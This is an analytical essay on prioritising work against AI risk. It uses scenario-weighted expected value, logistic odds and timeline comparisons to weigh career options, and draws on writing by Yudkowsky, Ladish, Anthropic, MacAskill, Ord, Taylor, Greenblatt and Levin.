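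Suppose there are two scenarios. In one, AI developers race each other (probability 60%, value 40). In the other, they agree on common safety rules (probability 40%, value 70). At the public institution, the biologist could make the agreement 2 percentage points likelier, which gains 0.02 × (70 − 40) = 0.6. At the AI company, she could raise the value of the race scenario from 40 to 41, which gains 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. (One person would achieve far less than this, but smaller numbers are harder to read.)

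The two jobs come out equal here, but they respond differently when the probabilities change. If a race had only a 20% chance, the company job would gain 0.2, while shifting 2 points toward agreement would still gain 0.6. When she improves the result within a scenario, her work counts only if that scenario happens. When she makes a scenario likelier, what matters is how much better it is than the scenario it replaces. So someone who thinks a treaty would be wonderful but unlikely may have more reason to campaign for it than to draft its inspection rules, unless having good rules ready would also make governments likelier to sign. (It may of course be hard to make an unlikely scenario likelier.)

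The formula leaves out the extra gain when an action makes a scenario both more likely and more valuable. If the institution also raised the value of the agreement scenario by 2, the formula would give 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, while the exact answer is 1.44. For a government that shifted 30 percentage points of probability to that scenario and raised its value by 20, the formula would give 17 instead of 23. The approximation is fine for a person or a small group, but a government should recalculate the whole sum.

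Whether an action changes a probability or a value also depends on how the planner divided the scenarios into classes. Action Z halved the chance of a police state within *No ASI*, which raised the value of that class for a gain of 1.0. If she had made the free society and the police state separate classes, Z would have moved 1.25 percentage points of probability from the police state to the free society, for the same gain (0.0125 × 80 = 1.0). She can therefore use whichever division makes the estimates easier.

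### Why influence peaks in contested scenarios

The change in value is usually the hardest number to estimate. To simplify, suppose each scenario ends in either success, worth 1, or failure, worth 0. The scenario's value is then its chance of success, *s*, and the number to estimate is how much a given effort changes *s*.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has an answer. An investor named Amber hopes that some advice would raise a badly led drone company's chance of building a secure product from 0% to 10%. Coral, a security expert, replies that effort multiplies the odds and doesn't add percentage points. If the odds are a million to one against the company, good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, which is still 0.0%. The same improvement does very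 different amounts of good depending on where a project starts:

| Chance of success before | After a fivefold improvement in the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 2% | 9.3% | 7.3 |
| 15% | 46.9% | 31.9 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 33.3 |
| 98% | 99.6% | 1.6 |

One person's push is much smaller than fivefold, and the effect of a small push is easy to approximate. Multiplying the odds of success adds a fixed amount to their logarithm, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)). Plotted against these log-odds, *s* follows the S-shaped logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat near 0% and 100%. The curve's slope is *s*(1 − *s*), so a small push that adds *d* to the log-odds raises the chance of success by about *d* × *s*(1 − *s*). The slope is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0196 at either 2% or 98%, so the same push raises the chance of success about 13 times as much in an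 evenly contested scenario as in a nearly settled one. Similarly, a bit more campaigning changes the winner of an election only if the race is close.

To compare scenarios, the planner multiplies this slope by the probability of each. Suppose she thinks AI might be easy to make safe, nearly hopeless, or somewhere in between:

| World | Probability | Chance of success | *p* × *s*(1 − *s*) | Share of available impact |
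|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 98% | 0.0059 | 14% |
| Contested | 10% | 50% | 0.0250 | 59% |
| Nearly hopeless | 60% | 2% | 0.0118 | 28% |

The contested world has about 60% of the available impact, although she thinks it is the least likely of the three. But the other two together have about 41%, which is a lot to ignore (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding).

A person's "p(doom)" is a poor guide to how much she can do. In this example, her overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.02, or about 36%. If she were known to be in a single contested world with a 36% chance of success, the slope would be 0.23. Her true average slope is the total of the fourth column, 0.043, which is less than a fifth of that, because most of her uncertainty is about which world she is in, and her effort can't change that.

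The calculation also assumes that effort acts on the odds, and some kinds of effort might not. A backup safeguard that works 1% of the time when everything else has failed would raise the chance of success by 0.01 × (1 − *s*). It would help most where failure is most likely, and about 91% of its impact would be in the nearly hopeless world. However, the backup would probably fail too in a world where every other measure fails, since that is more or less what people mean by calling a world hopeless. This objection seems right if the backup is a second version of a method that has already failed, but less obviously right if it is something quite different, such as a way to cut the power to a data center.

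### Conditioning and weighting

Many planners reason that effort is wasted where success is already certain or already impossible, so they take a shortcut and plan as if they live in the contested world. This is *conditioning* on influence. The alternative is *weighting* by influence, as in the table above, where the planner keeps probability and influence separate until multiplying them at the end.

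Conditioning on the contested world is harmless when all the projects being compared matter only there, but it can favor the wrong project when some also help in other worlds. Suppose one project raises the log-odds by 0.10 in the contested world and does nothing elsewhere, while another raises them by 0.07 in all three worlds. Someone who conditions compares 0.10 with 0.07 and picks the first. The contested world has a weight of 0.025, and the three worlds together have a weight of 0.0426. The first project therefore gains 0.10 × 0.025 = 0.0025 and the second gains 0.07 × 0.0426 = 0.0030, so the second is better.

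A planner who conditions also loses the difference between the easy and nearly hopeless worlds. They have the same slope, but the nearly hopeless world has twice the impact because it is twice as likely. If the biologist has to choose between a plan that would also help in a world somewhat worse than the contested case and one that would also help in a somewhat better world, she should lean toward the first.

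Assuming that she lives in the contested world also distorts her comparison of AI work with other options. Suppose an AI job would raise the log-odds of success by 0.1 in every world. In the contested world, her chance of success would rise from 50% to about 52.5%, but the probability-weighted average gain across all three worlds is only about 0.43 percentage points. Suppose also that pandemic work would do as much good, on average, as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of success with AI. Under her assumption, she compares 2.5 with 1 and takes the AI job, whereas weighting all three worlds would lead her to compare 0.43 with 1 and work on pandemics. She has overestimated the AI job almost sixfold, and she won't discover the error in her later planning.

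### Playing to your outs

A popular version of conditioning comes from card games, where an "out" is a card still in the deck that would rescue a losing player. If only winning counts, a player who is far behind should play as if she will draw an out, because otherwise she loses however well she plays.

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Ladish proposed playing to one's outs as an attitude to AI risk. Yudkowsky had argued that humanity was very likely doomed, that people should try to raise the log-odds of survival anyway, and that they should think of this as "dying with dignity". Ladish was willing to assume the first two claims but found the slogan depressing and doubted that people who thought this way would do their best work.

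Both sides of this exchange measure progress in log-odds, which makes sense when the odds are very low. Starting from a million to one against, nine fivefold improvements would bring the odds to almost two to one in favor. After seven of them, the chance of success is still only about 7%, and the last two raise it to 66%. The improvements multiply, so their order doesn't matter, and the people who made the early ones contributed as much as those who made the last, even though the early ones barely changed the probability. So the biologist should include other people's likely efforts when she estimates *s*. A problem that would be hopeless for her alone may be contested if many others are going to work on it.

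Critics have raised three main objections to playing to one's outs.

**Stacked assumptions.** In MIRI's dialogue, Amber eventually suggests that she should just assume Coral is wrong, since she can't win if Coral is right. Coral asks whether she does this often. She could perhaps understand someone doing it once in a lifetime, for a single unlikely assumption, but people who make a habit of it soon end up planning for a world with a probability of practically zero. Suppose the biologist assumes that advanced AI comes late, that governments cooperate, and that alignment is fairly easy, and gives each a 30% chance. If the three are independent, they are all true in only 0.3³ = 2.7% of futures. Even a plan that turned certain failure into certain success in all of those futures would add just 2.7 percentage points overall, so a plan that added 3 points everywhere would beat it. (If the assumptions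 tend to be true together, the figure could be as high as 30%, so it's worth checking.)

Weighting deals with the arithmetic problem because it keeps the 2.7% in the sum. Coral also worries that people make good plans only when they face their situation as it is. A planner who has spent a year imagining cooperative governments may misjudge the uncooperative ones she has to deal with.

**Misclassified worlds.** A poker player who needs one more heart, with nine left among the 46 cards she hasn't seen, knows her outs (the cards that would complete her hand) and her chance of drawing one, about 20%. With AI, nobody knows all the possible outcomes or their odds. A commenter on Ladish's post warned that people will play to the outs they can think of and wreck others they never noticed. Another pointed out that one possible out is that the situation is less bad than it looks, and that a desperate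 move would ruin it.

Ladish agreed that outs are very hard to find and admitted knowing of none, but argued that people with no path to victory will probably lose, whatever slogan they use. In the meantime, people can work on things that many possible outs would require. This is a reasonable reply, though it makes the advice quite close to ordinary good planning.

Checking the classification seems worth real effort. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the biologist is wrong about the nearly hopeless world and it is actually evenly contested. This possibility alone contributes 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.015, which is more than the whole class contributed before. The class's share of the available impact rises from 28% to 45%, slightly ahead of the world she originally labeled contested. If she had conditioned, she would have stopped considering that class.

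Someone who believes that all is lost unless one particular thing happens may conclude that lying, sabotage or even violence has no downside. Ladish addressed this worry in the post, but some readers found the answer too vague. Weighting scenarios by probability gives a more definite answer. For example, a reckless act might raise the chance of success in the contested world by 10 points but lower it in the easy world by 5 points, because it destroys trust between people who would otherwise have cooperated. Someone who conditions on the contested world sees only the 10-point gain. With the probabilities above, the gain is 0.1 × 10 = 1 point and the loss is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, so the act lowers the overall chance of success by 0.5 points, in addition to any direct harm to its victims.

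This answer depends on the probability she gives the easy world. If she gave it 5% instead of 30%, the loss would shrink to 0.25 points and the act's benefit would outweigh it. People considering something extreme have often convinced themselves that the easy world is very unlikely. A firm rule against such acts protects them better than a calculation whose inputs they choose. One commenter phrased the rule as "Don't get too clever" and recommended doing research, persuading friends, and volunteering for a sensible project.

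### Three scenarios at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is a good example of an organization using this kind of reasoning. It treats the difficulty of making advanced AI safe as a spectrum from very easy to impossible and divides it into the three scenarios that Convergence Analysis later borrowed for its grid. The company said what it would do in each:

| Scenario | How hard safety is | What Anthropic planned to contribute |
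|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are already largely enough | Faster benefits from AI; help for policymakers with misuse, automation and shifts in power |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Finding the risks, and developing and spreading safe training methods |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than humans | Evidence that safety methods don't work, and an alarm to stop development |

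Anthropic expected safety research to have an outsized effect in the intermediate scenarios, which is consistent with the logistic argument. Its "portfolio approach" was meant to improve results in those scenarios while also raising the alarm in pessimistic ones and being of some use in optimistic ones. This resembles weighting scenarios by probability and influence, but the document gives no probabilities, so readers can't check whether the portfolio matches them.

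The middle class of scenarios was also too broad to guide the choice of research projects, so the company split it. In "medium-easy" scenarios, it thought it could make a lot of progress by refining methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback based on written principles. In "medium-hard" ones, it considered mechanistic interpretability, which means studying a model's internal structure to work out what it is computing, the most promising approach. Someone choosing between the two would need to know which kind of scenario is more likely.

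The three scenarios fit the formula from the start of this discussion quite neatly. In the intermediate case, the company tries to improve the result of building advanced AI. In the pessimistic case, that is impossible by definition, so it tries to move probability toward futures where nobody builds it. A world can therefore be nearly hopeless for one kind of work and contested for another. Suppose that in the biologist's nearly hopeless world, safety research has a 2% chance of success, but a campaign to halt development has a 20% chance. The slope for the campaign is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and multiplied by the 60% probability it gives 0.096. That is almost four times what safety research offers in the contested world. If she works at a company whose main skill is technical research, she might easily overlook this. (Anthropic also develops AI for sale, so it has an interest in thinking that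 a careful developer can make a difference.)

Anthropic departs from simple weighting by treating some mistakes as worse than others. It warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists, and concluded that people should act as if they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have enough evidence that they aren't. Developers who overestimate the difficulty of safety lose time and money, but those who underestimate it may not get a chance to correct the mistake. This is also why the company put so much weight on finding out which scenario it was in. Better safety measurements would let developers demonstrate safety in the optimistic case, confirm that the risk is low in the intermediate case, and convince outsiders of the danger in the pessimistic one.

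### Should anyone expect to be unusually influential?

All these calculations rest on the assumption that people alive today can change how the arrival of advanced AI turns out. If so, they have more influence over the long-run future than almost anyone else will ever have, which some philosophers find suspicious.

*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) is the best-known expression of doubt that the present is an unusually influential time. MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much expected good a person can do by spending one unit of resources directly rather than investing it. This measure depends on knowledge as well as opportunity, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of later history but had no way of knowing it wouldn't have been influential.

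MacAskill then estimates how likely we are, before considering any evidence, to be among the million most influential people who will ever live. He treats each of us as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. By the same rule, someone in Scotland should start with a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of the 100 funniest people there. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, our starting chance of being among the most influential million is one in a hundred million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, it could be one in a million trillion.

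MacAskill compares the belief that we are at the hinge of history to seeing a supposedly shuffled deck come out in perfect order. Every order is very unlikely, but a perfect one would make you suspect that nobody had shuffled the deck, because that explanation fits much better. For the hinge of history, the other explanation is that we have reasoned badly. People notice what is happening around them more than what will happen in a thousand years, and those who want more action on extinction risks have a motive to find the case for it convincing.

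Raising the probability that we are unusually influential from one in a hundred million to one in ten would take evidence that favors the claim by a factor of about ten million. A well-run randomized trial with a just-significant result provides a factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. The case for our unusual influence rests mostly on informal arguments about future technology, and MacAskill doubts that such arguments could be millions of times stronger than a good trial.

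His second argument is that influence has been growing. A well-educated European in 1600 knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival and could have done nothing about them, so we would want that person to pass money on to us. By the same reasoning, we should pass our money on to people who will know more. Money invested at a 5% real return would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

An earlier version of this argument set the prior probability that ours was the most influential century at about one in 100,000 or one in a million. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, thought that almost everything depended on this prior and that it was wrong. Some events, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of one set of values, can happen only once. The chance that such an event happens in a given century should therefore be lower for later centuries, so early centuries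 deserve a larger share of the prior probability.

Ord estimated the chance of a pivotal event in the next century with Laplace's rule of succession, a standard method that gives an event that hasn't occurred in *n* periods a 1 in (*n* + 2) chance of occurring in the next one. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance is about one in 2,000. Ord thought it better to count human lives than years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which makes the chance about 5%, or 2.5% with a slightly different version of the rule. Modest evidence is then enough to raise the estimate above 10%.

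MacAskill objected that the rule gives absurd answers for similar questions. The first human would have had to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions more would follow. The result also depends heavily on whether one starts counting from, say, the first mammals or the industrial revolution. Ord replied that he would use the rule only where an event at one time rules out the same event later, which isn't true of strength. He added that MacAskill's prior seems too strong, because it would give extinction in the next century almost no chance.

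Ord and MacAskill were partly estimating different things. Ord's figure is the chance that something decisive happens, while MacAskill's is the chance that we are unusually able to do something about it. A decisive event that nobody can affect would raise only Ord's figure, but MacAskill's is the one that matters for choosing a job. Still, Ord seems to me to have the better argument on one point. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, everyone alive today is among the first 0.1% or so of all humans. The random-draw rule makes that very unlikely too, yet we know it would be true. If the most influential people all live early, being early improves our odds about a thousandfold, from one in a hundred million to one in 100,000. This is still far below 5%, but it shows how much a single observation can change such an estimate. *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2023) criticizes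 both of MacAskill's arguments and finds his definition of influence ambiguous.

MacAskill has since changed his view considerably. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said he had been informally comparing two ways of predicting the world. One assumes that broad trends will continue and that our time isn't special, and the other reasons from how things work in detail. He thought the detailed approach had done consistently better on COVID-19, solar power and AI. He also said the next five to ten years could be special because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He acknowledged that superforecasters don't share many of his views and that he wished he had kept a more formal record. The informal record is a real weakness, because people remember successful predictions more easily than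 failed ones.

The biologist can make some of her decisions without settling this. If she has overestimated her influence tenfold in every AI scenario, the contested world still accounts for 59% of her available impact across those scenarios, and the ranking of her AI jobs stays the same. But the overestimate would change how those jobs compare with pandemic work, or with saving money for someone better informed to spend later. To decide whether to save, she needs to compare her influence only with that of people she can pass resources to, and she may not have long to find them if advanced AI arrives within a few years.

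## How arrival dates change influence

People have analysed how influence varies with the arrival date of advanced AI in more detail than for any other strategic parameter. They compare how much good a year of someone's work would do if AI arrived in, say, 2027, 2035 or 2045. This comparison doesn't account for how likely each date is, so a planner has to estimate that too before acting on it.

### Does early arrival give more influence?

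Many people who work on AI risk think individual action has more influence if advanced AI arrives soon. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, listed the main reasons in a comment on Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Few people work on the problem now, so each one counts for more, and little will have changed if AI arrives soon. It is also easier to aim work at today's companies and methods than at ones that don't exist yet. He expects people to reason better about near and concrete problems. He also thinks early arrival is riskier, and that most kinds of work achieve more when the risk is higher.

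That last reason depends on how high the risk already is. On the logistic curve, a small push has an effect proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the chance of success. If early arrival lowers *s* from 90% to 70%, this product rises from 0.09 to 0.21, so the same push has more than twice the effect. If early arrival lowers *s* from 30% to 10%, the product falls from 0.21 to 0.09. An optimist should therefore expect more influence under early arrival, and a pessimist less. Greenblatt acknowledges that the point depends on his views on risk.

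Mia Taylor and William MacAskill give reasons why individual action could matter more if advanced AI arrives later in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). Money, trained researchers and knowledge all compound. The effective altruism movement, to which many of these researchers belong, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be about 2 to 6 times larger after eight more years and about 6 to 56 times larger after eighteen, if it doesn't decline or drift from its aims. Researchers would also understand the problem better, since they have analyzed some of the threats in depth only in the last few years. Governments would get more warning if AI improved more slowly.

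But growth doesn't clearly make one person more influential. A field ten times larger can do more in total, but the biologist adds less by joining it. Better-prepared governments may also solve the problem without her. A larger field and better-prepared governments are good reasons to save money or train students now, but weaker reasons to think that a single researcher will matter more in 2045.

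### Three dates and two kinds of work

Taylor and MacAskill compare three scenarios, which differ in when AI systems can do all the work of AI research:

| Date | Likely leader | State of the world | Progress afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | A leading American company | Much like today, with little AI use outside software and no binding treaties | Very fast, mostly through better software |
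| End of 2035 | Probably the US, possibly China | Governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI | Slower |
| End of 2045 | The US or China, about equally likely | AI is deeply embedded in the economy, and the safety field is 20 years older | Probably slowest, perhaps with a long period of human-level AI labor |

They then separate two ways to do good. One is to make AI takeover less likely. The other is to improve the futures in which no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Applied to a single date, the general formula for influence splits into two parts:

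- impact on takeover = increase in the chance of avoiding takeover × value of the future without takeover
- impact on trajectory = increase in the value of the future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

Arguments for early arrival usually concern only the first term of the first formula. A researcher may be able to prevent more takeovers if AI comes in 2027, but how much good that does depends on what happens to the world afterwards.

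### What the future is worth at each date

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without takeover. They assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best achievable one, and that several things have to go right to reach one. Each row gives Taylor's probability and then MacAskill's, assuming that the rows above it have gone well:

| What has to go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
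|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Published value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

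"Extreme concentration" means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Values are "good enough" if careful reflection would turn them into roughly the right ones. The fourth row covers people who fix their values too early or fall for corrupting ideas, and groups that fail to make bargains that would benefit all of them.

Each published value is the product of the four rows. The value for 2035 is 1.29 times the value for 2027 in Taylor's estimates and 1.54 times in MacAskill's, so the note reports that the future is worth 30–50% more on medium timelines than on short ones. The value for 2035 is also 1.93 times the value for 2045 in Taylor's estimates and 1.58 times in MacAskill's, which the note reports as 55–90% more. However, Taylor's entries for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14. Correcting this reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 in her estimates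 from 93% to about 75%.

Taylor and MacAskill agree on 2035, even though Taylor's figures are three to five times as high as MacAskill's. Most of that difference comes from the third row. MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that only people who start out broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism have good enough values, and few leaders would meet that standard.

The third and fourth rows also account for most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027. On Taylor's figures, they add 14% and 10%, while the first row adds 5%. These two rows have the least evidence behind them. Taylor calls her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels especially unsure about the fourth.

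For someone content with any future that avoids takeover, extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, only the first two rows matter, and 2035 is worth 4–6% more than 2027 and 8–10% more than 2045. The larger differences depend on the premise, which many people reject, that a merely good future has almost no value compared with a near-best one.

The other contestable premise concerns China. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, at 10%, 30% and 50% for the three dates, and the chance that the US does at 85%, 55% and 35%. She thinks dominance by China would have about a 50% chance of leading to extreme concentration of power, compared with 22%, 10% and 7% for dominance by the US. For 2045, these figures give a total risk of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.07 ≈ 27%, close to the 25% in her table. China accounts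 for more than 90% of that risk.

If she gave China the same risk as the US, the first row would become 79%, 92% and 94%, and the latest date would be the safest. A reader could defend that change on the grounds that nobody knows how either country will be governed in 20 years. A reader who thinks a dominant Communist Party would almost certainly leave power with a handful of people could move the numbers the other way. The premise also affects the third row, because MacAskill thinks good enough values are much more likely to have power if the US leads. In the fourth row, he sees one point in China's favor, because a state that controls information might protect people from dangerously persuasive ideas.

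Taylor and MacAskill have little confidence in this result. They had expected later dates to have the highest value, but changed their minds after considering China's growing influence. They say the short timeline could easily have come first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. They think it matters more that planners include the value of the future at all.

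### Break-even

Suppose a researcher could lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035. On Taylor's figures, this is worth 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027. To do as much good in the 2027 scenario, the researcher would have to lower the risk by 0.0027 / 0.21, or about 1.3 points. On MacAskill's figures, it would take about 1.5 points, which is the note's own example.

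So a researcher who could lower the risk by 1.2 points in 2027 would prevent more takeovers by working then than in 2035, but would have less influence by this measure. If only the first two rows are counted, the break-even is about 1.05 points, so the same researcher should prefer 2027.

This comparison treats each scenario as if it were certain. If 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the break-even doubles from 1.5 points to 3. The note also phrases its advice as a choice of which date to assume, but if a project would help at both dates, its benefits at both should count.

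Forethought draws different conclusions for different people. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once probably clear the 1.5-point bar, so they should give more weight to scenarios where advanced AI arrives early. In those scenarios, skilled people will be scarce but money will be plentiful, because investments in AI companies have made the safety community fairly rich.

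Funders should focus on scenarios in which advanced AI arrives closer to 2035. Few projects could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027, since new organizations have to hire and train people first. With more time, donors can increase their spending gradually. If AI then improves slowly enough, they may also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that can do research about as well as humans and are still under control. Anyone with such a system could run as many copies as the budget allowed, without hiring or training anyone.

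Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people trying to improve futures without takeover focus on later arrival dates, such as 2045. They think takeover is probably less likely then, because more people will have worked on preventing it and developers will have more time to use weaker, trusted AI systems to check stronger ones. However, they note that today's models learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to align, and a later kind of AI might not be. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% for 2027 and 85% for 2045, the same improvement to the future would be worth about 40% more at the later date.

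That holds only if people can improve the future as much in 2045 as in 2027, and the note leaves this open. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading companies, and they would lose much of that access if governments took over the projects or the lead moved to China.

The biologist can't decide what to do from these conclusions alone, because she has yet to learn the field and isn't a funder. But she could use the second row of the table when she considers pandemics. MacAskill expects catastrophes other than takeover to reduce the future's value by 1.5% if AI research is automated by 2027 and by 4.5% if that takes until 2045. The second figure is higher mainly because the dangerous period lasts longer. She could prevent only part of this loss, since some of it comes from war, but there is more for her to prevent if advanced AI arrives late.

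### Is there time for a master's degree?

Taylor and MacAskill compare whole scenarios. In *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, Trevor Levin applies similar reasoning to one career decision, whether to take an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's in public policy. Levin assumes that the degree makes each later year of work 40% more useful through 2036 and has no effect after that.

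Levin first uses a single arrival date, the end of 2033, and counts only the years before it. The person can work for seven years without the degree, or for five years with it at 1.4 times the usefulness. Five times 1.4 is seven, so the options tie.

Next he replaces the single date with a distribution, and the degree comes out slightly ahead. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance that advanced AI is still to come averages 90% in 2027–28, 70% in 2029–32 and 45% in 2033–36. Going straight to work gives 2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.45 = 6.4 useful years, and the degree gives 1.4 × (2.8 + 1.8) = 6.44. The degree does better than it did with a single date because AI may well arrive after 2033, and the earlier calculation gave those later years no weight.

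Levin then questions whether arrival is the right deadline, because people will make some of the most important decisions about AI, such as what to use it for, after it arrives. To estimate when the important decisions will fall, he uses rough figures that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. They put 15% of the total importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later. On these figures, taking the degree means losing 15 points and gaining 40% of the 45 points in 2029–36, or 18 points, so the case for the degree is clearer than before.

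Finally, Levin adjusts for influence. He counts work before 2029 three times as heavily as work in 2029–36, and work after 2036 a third as heavily. Multiplying importance by influence and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives what he calls the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". The lower rows repeat the calculation with milder multipliers:

| | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 |
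|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision importance | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Levin's multipliers | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Importance × influence | 45 | 25 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Share of the total | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| Milder multipliers | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance × influence | 22.5 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| Share of the total | 21% | 23% | 19% | 37% |

With Levin's multipliers, the person would give up 45 to gain 18 by doing the degree, so they should start work right away. Levin adapted the multipliers from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and he thinks they could be totally wrong.

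The milder multipliers halve the share before 2029 and almost triple the share after 2036. A funder who divided a budget in proportion to these shares would spend it very differently. The student's decision stays the same, because taking the degree still means giving up 22.5 to gain 18. The degree is the better choice only if the early multiplier is below 18/15, or 1.2.

The multiplier for the years after 2036 doesn't affect the student's choice, because Levin assumed that the degree stops mattering by then. If the 40% boost lasted into those years, the degree would gain 34 with the milder multipliers, more than the 22.5 it would lose. With Levin's own multipliers, it would gain only 23, which is still less than it would lose. So with modest multipliers, the choice depends on how long the benefits of a degree last, which a student could ask older colleagues about.

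The calculation should also include the value of the future, since Levin's multipliers cover only how far someone can lower the risk. If Forethought is right that success is worth 30–50% more when AI arrives in the 2030s, an early multiplier of 3 falls to between 2 and 2.3, which is still well above 1.2. This adjustment is unnecessary if Greenblatt's importance figures already account for the difference in value.

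The example also assumes that each year's work affects only decisions made in the same period. But someone who helps draft an inspection law in 2027 could influence decisions in 2035, and would also learn on the job. Both points favor starting work early. Levin still regards a master's as one of the safer long-term investments, because a graduate can adapt to however the 2030s turn out, while someone doing research now for that period has to guess what AI will look like then.

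### Planning with a broad distribution

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord complains that people argue over whether timelines are short or long when the evidence supports neither. He forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

Even people known for expecting advanced AI soon give a wide range of possible dates. Ord cites Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its median was 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival within about a year and a 10% chance of it taking more than 25 years. The probability of arrival was 28% for the current US presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later ones. Under this forecast, a planner who prepared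 only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

Single dates also mislead listeners. Ord thinks nearly everyone who hears "four years" will understand it as three to five, and will dismiss the forecaster if nothing has happened by then. He suspects that some of the disagreement about timelines is only apparent. His own distribution is consistent both with the claim that AI could transform the world within a few years and with the claim that it will more likely take 10 or 20.

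Ord concludes that people who work on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, building an organization, finishing a PhD or writing a book. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book needs about five years to have an effect. But he gives only a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so the risk of being too late lowers the book's expected value by 20%.

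Ord acknowledges that this leaves out the extra influence of direct work now, which can matter more than the risk of being late. An invented example puts the two together. Suppose direct work is worth 3 if AI arrives within five years and 1 if it arrives later, while a book is worth nothing in the first case and 2 in the second. With Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, direct work is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 and the book 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so he should write. Greenblatt's comment gives a 50% chance of full automation of AI research within five years. At 50%, direct work is worth 2 and the book 1. The two are equal at 25%. (Greenblatt's milestone may come well before Ord's, so some of the gap between 20% and 50% could be a difference of definition.)

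Greenblatt also replies that work aimed at early arrival tends to stay useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival helps less if AI comes early. In the example, this claim concerns the value of direct work if AI comes late. If that value is 1.5 instead of 1, direct work is the better choice whenever the chance of early arrival is above about 14%, including at Ord's 20%. If the value is 0.5, the chance has to be above one third.

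The higher figure has some merit because, as Taylor and MacAskill also point out, people who come together to prepare for early arrival form a research community that can move on to other problems. But some of this work could do harm if AI comes late. Ord worries that people will compromise their principles to please the companies and politicians now in charge, or make alarming statements that discredit them by 2035. Another commenter complains that AI companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify pushing the technology forward themselves. Greenblatt thinks such harms are usually small. His view rests on his own expectations and Ord's rests on a few successful projects, so neither has shown how well work usually transfers.

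Greenblatt is most sympathetic to a different objection, that much of the work should go into improving futures without AI takeover and that this work has more influence when AI arrives late. This is close to Forethought's position. Greenblatt rejects both claims but is very uncertain.

### Have the dates moved?

When Rob Wiblin interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours in July 2026, Ord's median date for the arrival of advanced AI was still 2038, though he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months. He agreed that work aimed at early arrival has special advantages, but rejected the advice that everyone should choose projects that produce results within a year or two. He would rather have different people specialize in different arrival dates.

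By the spring, Greenblatt had raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30% (Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, 2026). He had seen AI systems complete software projects that would take people months or years, as long as the results were easy to check. Levin's post cites Greenblatt's figure of 25% by September 2028, which already reflects this change.

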